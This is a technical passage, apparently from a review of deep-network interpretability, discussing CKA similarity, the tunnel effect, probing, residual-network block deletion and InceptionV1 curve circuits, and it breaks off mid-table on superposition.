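Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without labels. Researchers run a set of images through the network and store one layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each image and a column for each feature. They do the same for another layer, Y, and subtract the mean from every column. The table XXᵀ then contains a similarity score for each pair of images, according to the first layer, and YYᵀ contains the scores according to the second. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

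$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(XX^{\top},\,XX^{\top})}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(YY^{\top},\,YY^{\top})}}$$

In its simplest form, HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, times a constant that cancels in the fraction. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if the products sum to 0. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, so it would not detect the rotation that Bau and colleagues used to eliminate most of AlexNet's nameable units.

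If researchers compute the CKA similarity of every pair of layers and plot the results as a heatmap, a run of similar layers appears as a bright block. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found such blocks in networks that were very wide or very deep for their task. This similarity alone does not show that the layers in a block form a functional stage.

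A small example shows why that could be a mistake. Take four photographs of a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. The indoor dog and the outdoor car were photographed by day, and the other two at night. In layer A, one feature equals 10 for dogs and −10 for cars, and a second equals 1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Layer B has the same dog-or-car feature, but its second feature equals 1 by day and −1 at night. The sum of products between the two layers' tables is 160,000, and each table's sum with itself is 160,016, so CKA is 0.9999 even though one layer records the setting and the other the time of day. Without the large shared feature, CKA would be 0.

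Real blocks arise in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues traced them to the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. The layers of a block preserve this component and pass it on, and when the researchers removed it, the block mostly disappeared. In a later paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same three researchers found that a small group of images with similar statistics, such as a shared background colour, dominates the component. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights have different dominant components. The blocks form early in training, but the images that dominate them keep changing.

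A bright block may therefore mostly reflect how the layers treat a few unusual images. It still carries some information about the network, since Nguyen and colleagues could remove some layers inside a block with little loss of accuracy. But a functional stage has to do a distinct job on ordinary images, and CKA alone cannot establish that.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Tunnel Effect* that a sufficiently large network trained to classify images splits into two parts. The first part, the extractor, builds a representation in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress that representation and add little to accuracy.

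They tested VGG and ResNet networks, as well as multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32×32-pixel photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and on CINIC-10, a larger collection with 10 classes. They then trained a probe on every layer and defined the start of the tunnel as the first layer whose probe reached 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. They also tried a stricter threshold of 98 percent.

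| Network | Training images | Tunnel starts (95% rule) | Tunnel starts (98% rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

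In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the curve of probe accuracy bends clearly at layer 7, where it comes close to final accuracy, and the boundary falls there with both thresholds. In ResNet-34 on the same images, changing the threshold by three percentage points moves the boundary by nine layers, so accuracy must rise slowly over those layers.

The second sign of a tunnel is a fall in rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. Masarczyk and colleagues calculated the singular values σ of the activations' covariance matrix and counted those larger than a thousandth of the largest:

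$$\mathrm{rank} = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i > 10^{-3}\,\sigma_1 \,\}$$

In the later layers of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the rank dropped to about ten, the number of classes. Activations for images of the same class moved closer together, and the class centres moved farther apart. ResNet-34 kept a higher rank, which spiked at layer 29, the end of its second-to-last architectural stage. Without shortcuts, the spike disappeared and probe accuracy levelled off two layers earlier, which suggests that shortcuts make the division between earlier and later layers less distinct.

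The reconstruction scores of Spiridonov and colleagues fit this account. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, the linear decoder scored 0.98 when the network had been trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it had been trained on CIFAR-100. The gap was the same when the probed layer had random weights. This suggests that the gap comes from the layer's inputs, which contain little information to lose when they vary in only a few directions.

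Masarczyk and colleagues also found that extra layers mostly lengthen the tunnel. In perceptrons of different depths, the extractor ended at the same layer, and in both VGG-16 and VGG-19 it took up seven layers for CIFAR-10. Training on fewer classes tended to shorten the extractor. A task thus seems to need a certain number of layers.

The compression makes the later layers less useful when someone reuses the network for new classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. The last layer before the tunnel usually gave the best results, and accuracy and rank both fell from layer to layer within the tunnel. The later layers had discarded differences between images that were not needed to tell the original ten classes apart. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes a related pattern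 in transformers, in which the best layer for a probe moves earlier as the new data differ more from the training data.

### Are the later layers idle?

The tunnel adds little, and its weights changed much less during training than those of the extractor. Yet when Masarczyk and colleagues reset these weights to their values before training, the network's performance "deteriorated significantly", though they do not say by how much. They observe that the rank of the deeper layers collapses within the first few training steps, but they do not explain why such small changes in the weights matter so much.

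How probes work may be part of the answer. A probe's weights are newly trained to fit the layer's activations, whatever form they take. The network's own final layer has fixed weights that suit the trained tunnel's output, and resetting the tunnel changes that output. The tunnel may therefore add little to what a new classifier could extract, even though the existing classifier depends on it.

Another experiment tested whether tunnels are interchangeable. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each task. Joining the first extractor to the second tunnel barely changed accuracy on the first task (92.5 percent, against 92.0 percent with its own tunnel). Joining the second extractor to the first tunnel also barely changed accuracy on the second task (93.7 percent, against 93.9 percent). They conclude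 that the tunnel compresses in the same way whatever the task. But the second tunnel began as a copy of the first and may have changed little during the second round of training, so the swap is weaker evidence than it would be with two tunnels trained separately.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. This time the swap greatly reduced accuracy. With 224×224-pixel images, it fell from 74 to 54 percent on the first task and from 78 to 46 percent on the second. In this network, the layers that the 95 percent rule assigned to the tunnel had learned task-specific features.

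### When the tunnel weakens or disappears

The swap was a small part of a much larger test. Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks, including some vision transformers, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes for training, and tested each network on eight other collections, such as photographs of birds, flowers and aircraft. They measured the tunnel by how much accuracy on the new images declines toward the end of the network:

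$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

Here a_m is the highest probe accuracy at any layer, and a_p is the accuracy at the penultimate layer, just before the network's own classifier. A network with no decline scores 100.

Of the 64 networks, 39 had a strong tunnel (a score below 80), 13 a medium one, 8 a weak one and 4 a negligible one (95 or above). These counts depend on which networks the researchers chose to train, so they are less informative than the controlled comparisons and can't be used to estimate how common tunnels are in practice. For example, the researchers trained half of the networks without augmentation, the routine practice of randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

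| Change | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add augmentation | 64 | 78 |
| Train on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 36 | 73 |
| Omit the first two pooling layers of a VGG (32×32 images) | 65 | 84 |
| Deepen a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89 | 69 |

Harun and colleagues divided the same number of training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes and found that the tunnel was weaker when there were more classes. Adding more images per class had a relatively small effect.

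Training on larger images usually raised the score too. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 trained on 32×32-pixel images scored 41, and one trained on 224×224 images scored 81. The effect across all the paired comparisons was small, partly because small transformers trained without augmentation scored lower when trained on larger images.

Receptive fields may explain some of the effect of image size in VGG-19, since layers that already receive the whole image have no new surroundings to combine. By the formula of Araujo and colleagues, the network's receptive field first exceeds 32 pixels at layer 7, where its tunnel begins on CIFAR-10. On a 224-pixel photograph, the field does not cover the full width until layer 16, the last convolution. This can't be the general explanation, because ResNet-34's field passes 32 pixels within its first eight layers, long before its tunnel starts, and perceptrons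 have tunnels even though each of their units receives the whole image from the beginning.

Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes: two ResNet-50s, two ConvNeXts and four vision transformers. They conclude that only the ResNet-50s have a tunnel. The ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 82.0, and the one first trained without labels scored 86.2. They describe the effect as weak, although both scores fall in the medium range of their own scale. The two ConvNeXts scored 95.9 and 95.4, barely above the threshold at which a tunnel counts as negligible. The networks also differed in size and training method, so the contrast does not show that ConvNeXt's architecture prevents tunnels.

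The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The ResNet-50 trained with labels kept more than 99 percent of its best accuracy on STL-10, a collection of images of everyday animals and vehicles. On images of 100 types of aircraft, it kept only 37 percent, falling from about 46 percent correct at its best layer to 17 percent at the end of the network. ImageNet has very few labels for aircraft, so preserving the differences between airliners would have done little to reduce the network's training error.

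Even for a single network, the layer where the tunnel begins depends on which accuracy defines it. Harun and colleagues give the example of a 17-layer VGG trained on 100 ImageNet classes at 32×32 pixels. Its probes for those classes reach 95 percent of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new data sets begins to fall at layer 9. The tunnel takes up three of the 16 layers before the classifier by the first definition and eight by the second.

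The two definitions can give different answers about whether a tunnel exists. In the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed, accuracy was 61 percent after the second-to-last block and 69 percent after the last. This network has no tunnel under the 95 percent rule, because 61 is below 95 percent of 69, which is about 66. Yet ResNet-50 is the only ImageNet architecture that has a tunnel under the transfer measure. The two studies used different weights and probes, which may account for some of the difference.

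Harun and colleagues therefore propose a revised hypothesis, in which the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images and takes up the whole network if they are diverse enough. They offer no single measure of diversity, so the revised hypothesis predicts which way the boundary will move but not the layer where it will lie. If they are right, a two-part division is common in large networks trained on small, simple data sets but does not occur in every convolutional classifier.

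### Information that can be read but is not used

Most of these boundaries rest on what a probe can read. Whether the network itself uses that information is a separate matter, and the final layer of ResNet-50 shows how far the two can come apart. This layer turns 2,048 pooled features h into 1,000 class scores:

$$z = Wh + b$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and 1,000 scores have 999 independent differences. Changing the features by δ changes the scores by Wδ, and the probabilities stay the same whenever Wδ adds an equal amount to every score. With 2,048 features, at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions of change leave the probabilities unchanged. A probe can use all of these directions. If a property of the photograph affected the features only along them, the probe could recover it perfectly even though it would have no influence on the label.

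The argument is less clear-cut for earlier layers because later layers respond nonlinearly to their input. But the shortcuts in a ResNet can carry information through many blocks even if none of them uses it.

Probes do find information with no obvious use. Harun and colleagues could classify 102 kinds of flower with 60 percent accuracy from the last features of the ResNet-50 trained with labels, although ImageNet has labels for only a few flowers. The network can't use the information that separates the other kinds to name them. That information might still help it recognize something else, such as a bee or a vase, but we can't learn from a probe whether it does.

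A different choice of probe would not show whether the network uses the information a layer contains. Spiridonov and colleagues describe a disagreement over how powerful probes should be when measuring what a layer contains. Some researchers prefer the simplest probe, so that they can credit its success to the layer. Others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates what the layer contains. Even if a probe could recover an object's outline from a late layer, the network might still choose its label by texture. To find out what the network uses, an experimenter has to intervene in it, for example by ablation.

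In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that the top layer of a network built for object recognition predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, while a middle layer better predicted those in V4, an earlier one. Many researchers took such matches as evidence that networks and brains process images in the same order, but a layer can also predict an area's activity through shared variation that plays no part in recognition. In 2022, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love used a stricter test. They translated recorded brain activity into the activations of a network layer, replaced the layer's own activations with the result, and checked whether the network could still recognize the object. Activity from every area they tested along the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects, worked best in the later layers, even when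 it came from early visual areas. They suggest that feedback connections carry information about objects from late areas back to early ones. Standard convolutional classifiers have no such connections, so the order of areas in visual cortex is weak evidence for a matching order of functional stages in the network.

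## What happens when layers are removed or reordered?

Removing a layer from a plain network such as VGG makes the classifier fail. This is what we would expect if each layer built a new description of the image from the one before it, because the next layer would receive an input it could not use. Residual networks mostly keep working when a layer is removed, and researchers disagree about why.

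### Deleting and swapping blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer VGG and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then deleted one layer or block at a time without retraining. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion. Deleting any one VGG layer raised the error to about 90 percent, which is chance for ten classes.

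Veit and colleagues deleted individual blocks from a ResNet with 54 residual blocks by removing a block's update F(x) and keeping only its shortcut. The complete network had an error of 6.10 percent. Deleting a block didn't noticeably change the error unless it was one of the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the feature maps, and even then the effect was modest. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, although its downsampling blocks mattered more.

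Error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more of the network's 54 blocks at once. With 10 blocks deleted, error was around 20 percent, more than three times that of the intact network, though they call this drop in performance slight. With 20 deleted, performance dropped severely.

They also swapped random pairs of blocks, and error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. Only blocks that work on maps of the same size can be swapped, and they left the downsampling blocks in place. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed sequence of steps within an architectural stage, but it doesn't show that whole stages could be swapped.

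VGG's collapse when a layer is deleted is also weaker evidence than it seems that its layers do distinct jobs in sequence. Channel 17 of one VGG layer has no particular relation to channel 17 of the next, so deleting a layer sends the wrong maps to every filter after it, even if the deleted layer only renumbered its channels. In a ResNet, the shortcut adds channel 17 of a block's input to channel 17 of its output, so all the blocks in a stage share one numbering.

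### An ensemble of paths

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by writing out the shortcuts. For two blocks,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

With two residual blocks, a signal can pass through both, either one or neither, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so 54 blocks give 2^54 paths, or about 18 quadrillion. The number of paths that pass through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient "54 choose k". Path lengths therefore average 27 blocks, with a standard deviation of √54/2, or about 3.7.

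Deleting one block from a ResNet removes half of the paths through it, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. Veit and colleagues compare the ResNet to an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose predictions are combined to choose the label. An ensemble loses little accuracy when a few members are removed, and its error rises smoothly as more are removed.

Veit and colleagues also measured which paths matter in training. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, which the algorithm computes backwards from the output. They sampled individual paths of each length and found that the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they concluded that almost all of the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long,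 which make up only 0.45 percent of all paths. They then trained a new network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that most paths were roughly in that range. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the original network's 6.10 percent.

Long paths therefore seem unnecessary for training. They may still matter when the trained network labels a photograph, because a path can carry a signal forward even if almost no gradient flows back through it.

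The account also has to explain why the network survives when most of its short paths are gone. If d of n blocks are deleted, the share of paths of length x that remain is

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting 10 of a ResNet's 54 blocks leaves 34 percent of the 5-block paths, 10 percent of the 10-block paths and 1.5 percent of the 17-block paths, yet the network still labels about 80 percent of the images correctly. The paths are not separate, unlike the members of an ensemble that could keep working independently after such a loss. They share weights, and the second block receives the sum of its two inputs. Applying a ReLU to that sum can give a different result from applying it to each input and adding the results. For example, max(0, 3 − 2) is 1, while max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) is 3.

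Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put the ensemble account into a formula. They multiply every block's update by a number λ and expand the result in powers of λ:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda\sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The first sum has one term for each block acting alone. The second has one for each pair of blocks, and because F′ is a derivative, each term describes how the earlier block's update changes the later block's. Adding depth adds terms, much as adding members enlarges an ensemble. But the first few terms are a good approximation only when the updates are small, and an ordinary ResNet has λ = 1. Dherin and Munn tested how λ affects training on CIFAR-10 but did not delete any blocks. Their formula therefore supports writing a ResNet as a sum of terms, but it is not evidence that a trained ResNet relies mainly on short paths.

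Comparing whole networks has not settled this either. In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) calculated the average path length of eight VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet models and trained them on CIFAR-10. Accuracy correlated about as strongly with average path length (0.93) as with the number of layers (0.94), and they acknowledge that eight models are too few to separate the two.

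### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, object that the ensemble account does not explain how a block can still work when the blocks before it change. They propose that all the blocks in an architectural stage estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones improve it. If one block is missing, the next receives a noisier version of its usual features and can still work mostly as before. Swapping two blocks does limited harm for the same reason.

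On this account, the network forms a new kind of feature only where the map size changes, so the architectural stages would also be functional stages. That would explain why downsampling blocks matter more than other blocks. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 probes described earlier did not jump at two of the three boundaries between stages, but a new kind of feature does not necessarily make the classes easier to separate.

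Greff and colleagues state their proposal as a condition on each feature. If a is its value after block k and A is the value it converges to, then the average error over all images should be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[a^{k} - A] = 0$$

In a ResNet-50 tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average error in the blocks' estimates of the final values was close to zero in the first three stages, but the blocks in the fourth stage underestimated those values. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage.

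This test is lenient because detectors for different things, such as dogs and carpets, could have the same average over many images. If a stage's final output is used in place of A, the shrinking spread is also unsurprising, since a running total usually gets closer to its final value as fewer additions remain.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tested more directly whether blocks improve the answer. The loss L is the quantity that training reduces, and it is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. For a small update F(h) to the activations h,

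$$L(h + F(h)) \approx L(h) + F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

so a block lowers the loss if its update points against the gradient. In four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the updates did so on average at every block, and most clearly at the late ones.

In two of the four networks, the first block's update was up to twice as large as its input, and deleting that block drastically reduced accuracy, while deleting most late blocks had little effect. The other two networks, a standard 110-layer ResNet and a wider one, showed no such drop. They have extra convolutions on the shortcuts between stages, and Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that these build many of the new features. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) similarly reports that, after the first block of each stage, updates are tiny compared with their inputs.

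*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) reports that, in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, the first and last blocks of each stage were more sensitive to filter removal than the blocks in between. This fits less well with the idea that later blocks only make ever smaller corrections, since the last blocks should then have been among the least sensitive.

If late blocks all do the same job, it should also be possible to repeat one. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the 110-layer ResNet 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images, where a small change in probability would flip the answer, rose from 43 to 53 percent. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images. The loss on the full test set got worse.

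In a larger test, researchers made all the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage use the same weights. This worked badly until they gave each block its own batch normalization. The network then had an error of 6.62 percent, compared with 6.13 percent for the full 110-layer ResNet and 6.99 percent for a 38-layer one with about as many weights. Late blocks thus have enough in common to share most of their weights, though the network loses some accuracy.

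The two accounts are compatible when each block makes only a small update. The next block's input then hardly changes, so the network behaves roughly like a sum of separate contributions, each of which can also be a small correction. Jastrzębski and colleagues think both accounts may explain part of the success of ResNets.

### Resetting layers

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset a layer's weights to their random values from before training, instead of deleting the layer, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the classifier and ambient if resetting it does little harm.

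In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were critical, but the late ones could be reset to their initial random weights with little loss of accuracy. In the deletion experiment, by contrast, removing any VGG layer ruined the network's accuracy. Training may have adapted the neighbouring layers to a layer's initial weights, so that they can still use its output after a reset. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread across the network, often at the start of a stage. Residual blocks that still worked after a reset to their initial weights also worked with new random weights, probably because the shortcut carries most of the signal.

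Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets in which every block except the first of each stage kept its random starting weights. They trained other ResNets without these untrained blocks. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Images | Network | Complete | One block reset (average) | Blocks never trained | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
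| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The errors are high because Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without batch normalization. When they tested networks with it, they still found the contrast between critical and ambient layers.

Even when a network tolerated resetting each of several layers alone, it generally did not tolerate resetting them together. This may be why resetting a whole tunnel did so much damage in the experiment by Masarczyk and colleagues. Choosing the layers carefully helped. By resetting every other block, Zhang and colleagues could reset up to about half of the layers at once.

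### Why a deletion can be harmless

Most blocks must do something, because deleting or resetting many of them together does serious damage. Deleting one block can still be harmless, because a block can contribute to a score without changing the label. Suppose ten blocks each add 1 to the "dog" score, and the "cat" score stays at 6. Deleting any one block leaves "dog" ahead by 9 to 6, but deleting five makes the label "cat". Error rates would therefore reveal the blocks' contributions only after several deletions.

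Another possibility is that the remaining blocks compensate. In the example they don't, since each still adds exactly 1. To demonstrate compensation, researchers would have to record the later blocks' updates before and after a deletion and show that the changes make up for the loss. Error rates alone can't show whether the blocks compensated or the margin was large enough to absorb the loss. Veit and colleagues tested a network trained with stochastic depth, which switches off random blocks during training and so encourages the others to work without them. It tolerated deletions only slightly better than an ordinary ResNet, so the tolerance does not depend on training with missing blocks.

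CIFAR-10 images may also be too easy to show what the blocks do. In the table, leaving out most of ResNet-152's blocks before training raises the error by only 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by almost 10 on ImageNet. Many of the blocks are hardly needed for CIFAR-10, so deleting them reveals little about what they do on a harder task. Depth also matters. Resetting one block on ImageNet raised the error by an average of 3.8 points in ResNet-50, with large differences between blocks, but by only 0.7 in ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues also found that many ResNet-18 blocks that could be reset with little effect on CIFAR-10 became sensitive on ImageNet. The single-deletion result is therefore strongest for very deep networks on easy images, although the 200-layer ImageNet network shows that easy images don't fully explain it.

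### What blocks do only together

Deleting one block at a time cannot measure effects that depend on a combination of blocks. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in two ImageNet networks by switching off every possible combination. They tested all 256 combinations of ResNet-18's 8 blocks on 10,000 photographs, and all 65,536 combinations of ResNet-34's 16 blocks on 1,000 photographs.

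Let v(T) be the score of the predicted class when only the blocks in the set T are active. The joint effect of a set S is then

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The interaction between two blocks A and B is the part of their combined effect that neither produces alone. It equals v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), where v is the network's score when only the listed blocks and the shortcuts are kept. Adding up the corresponding terms for every set of blocks, including single blocks and the empty set, gives the full network's score exactly.

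Averaging the outputs of all the reduced networks gave the same label as the complete network for only 0.6 percent of images in ResNet-18 and 2.5 percent in ResNet-34. This rules out a literal vote among subnetworks, at least in these two fairly shallow ResNets.

Yan and colleagues then squared the joint effects and added them up for each group size. The totals peaked at groups of 5 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. This is partly because there are many more medium-sized groups than small ones, but both peaks lie above the middle size. Scaling down the updates moved the peaks towards smaller groups, but it also substantially changed the networks' predictions. These ResNets therefore do not work as a series of small, nearly independent corrections.

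However, large joint effects can come from redundancy between blocks as well as cooperation. Suppose either of two blocks is enough to raise a score from 0 to 1. Each then has an effect of 1 alone, and their joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both blocks are needed, neither has an effect alone, and their joint effect is 1. Deleting one block leaves the score at 1 in the first case and lowers it to 0 in the second, but the squared joint effect is 1 in both. The peaks reported by Yan and colleagues could therefore come from redundancy, cooperation or both.

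The strongest groups also varied with the image and the predicted class, around a core that all images shared. A block may therefore be important for some classes even if deleting it hardly changes the average error. The typical size of the groups changed little with image difficulty, which does not support the idea that easy photographs need only simple combinations of blocks.

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) subtracted from running language transformers the effect that a group of neighbouring layers produces only together. This did more damage than a random change of the same size in all 35 combinations of model and group size. They also warn that a layer with weak interactions is not necessarily safe to remove, because it may contribute a great deal on its own.

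## Has anyone traced a classification from pixels to label?

Removing a layer can show that a network needs it, but not what the layer computes. To trace a classification, researchers would have to identify the features in each layer and explain how the weights build them from the previous layer's features, up to the class score. The most detailed attempt is the Circuits project, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2020 and 2021. They explained parts of InceptionV1's early layers almost weight by weight but did not trace the computation through to the label.

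*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out the approach. It defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units, though often a single unit is enough. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 has three convolutions followed by nine inception modules. *Summit* (2019), a paper on a visualization tool, lists the modules as mixed3a and 3b, mixed4a to 4e, and mixed5a and 5b. The project's best-studied units are in mixed3b, the second module.

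### Ten units that detect curves

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months checking whether these units really detect curves (*Curve Detectors*, 2020).

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded variety in the images. Photographs were harder to interpret, because many of those that most strongly activated one unit, number 379, showed clocks, and the unit could have been detecting either clocks or the curves in them. The researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to get that input's contribution to the unit's value before its ReLU. The images they synthesized from these contributions showed curves, so the unit was responding to the clocks' curves. The calculation is slightly simplified because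 it ignores a 1×1 convolution in the layer, which has its own ReLU.

Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. The groups corresponded closely to different levels of activation, and strong activations came reliably from curves.

Strong activations are very rare, though. Unit 379 is active in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly, so its weak activations could matter more than its strong ones. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 10 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's output. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, since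 many images without an obvious curve turned out to contain a faint one. If they are wrong, something else causes almost half of the unit's output.

Drawings gave the researchers more control than photographs. Some drawn curves raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles excited the unit less than smooth curves did. But tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers call the detectors fragile.

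### How the weights build a curve

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. Those in mixed3b receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights that connects one simple curve detector to one mixed3b curve detector. The weights along the shape of the curve are positive if the two detectors prefer the same orientation and negative if they prefer opposite orientations.

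Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curve passes through five positions in the grid. At each position, a simple detector for the right orientation has a weight of 0.4, and one for the opposite orientation has a weight of −0.4. A curve that fits at all five positions contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2. A curve that bends the other way contributes −2, and a straight line that fits only at the middle position contributes 0.4. Detectors that prefer other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated, so anyone who understands one of the ten circuits understands most of the others.

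The remaining steps back to the pixels are short. Edge filters in the first layers combine into detectors for short lines, and these combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* found signs of a similar construction in AlexNet.

The 2022 paper examined a unit that responds to concentric circles and removed connections that mattered little for its response to a circular arc. The unit relied on separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, but on the same set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation.

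The project's strongest evidence is a replacement circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors without any training. They used a small Python program to set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers, following their description of the trained circuit's algorithm. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the trained ones did, but coped less well with varied colours and textures.

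*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes this match as confirmation that the researchers had correctly broken down this part of InceptionV1. The match does show that the algorithm they describe is enough to detect curves. But the trained units may also do other things, since Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many small weights. Comparing how units respond to drawings also does not measure how much the network's labels depend on those units.

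Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not checked that the same weights connect the same features in each network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar sequence from colour contrast to lines to curves in a vision transformer, so this sequence may not depend on convolution.

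### Dogs, cars and the rest of the network

The project also traced some circuits that are deeper in the network than the curve circuits and closer to the label. One spans four layers and responds to dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later units receive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. A network could have used a simpler method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues note that some connections bypass the two pathways.

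Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of talk slides, that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks from this circuit caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides give no error rates. The result shows that the detector affects the label of some photographs, but not how the network gets from that detector to "beagle" instead of "basset".

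A unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, so its weights encode where the parts are as well as what they are. The next layer has no unit devoted to cars. The network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, which makes the signal much harder to follow to the label.

Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in early vision. The group's catalogue of early vision covers the first five layers, from the first convolution to mixed3b, and contains 1,056 units. If the 80 percent refers to these, the group understood about 850 of them and about 2,150 of the nearly 9,000 later units, or 24 percent, so coverage was lower in the layers closer to the label. "Quite well" is the group's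 own judgement, and it had studied some units in the catalogue for only a few minutes. Olah wrote that nobody completely understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues called the spreading of the car signal superposition. A small example shows how it can work. Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent three features, each either absent or present:

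| Photograph shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
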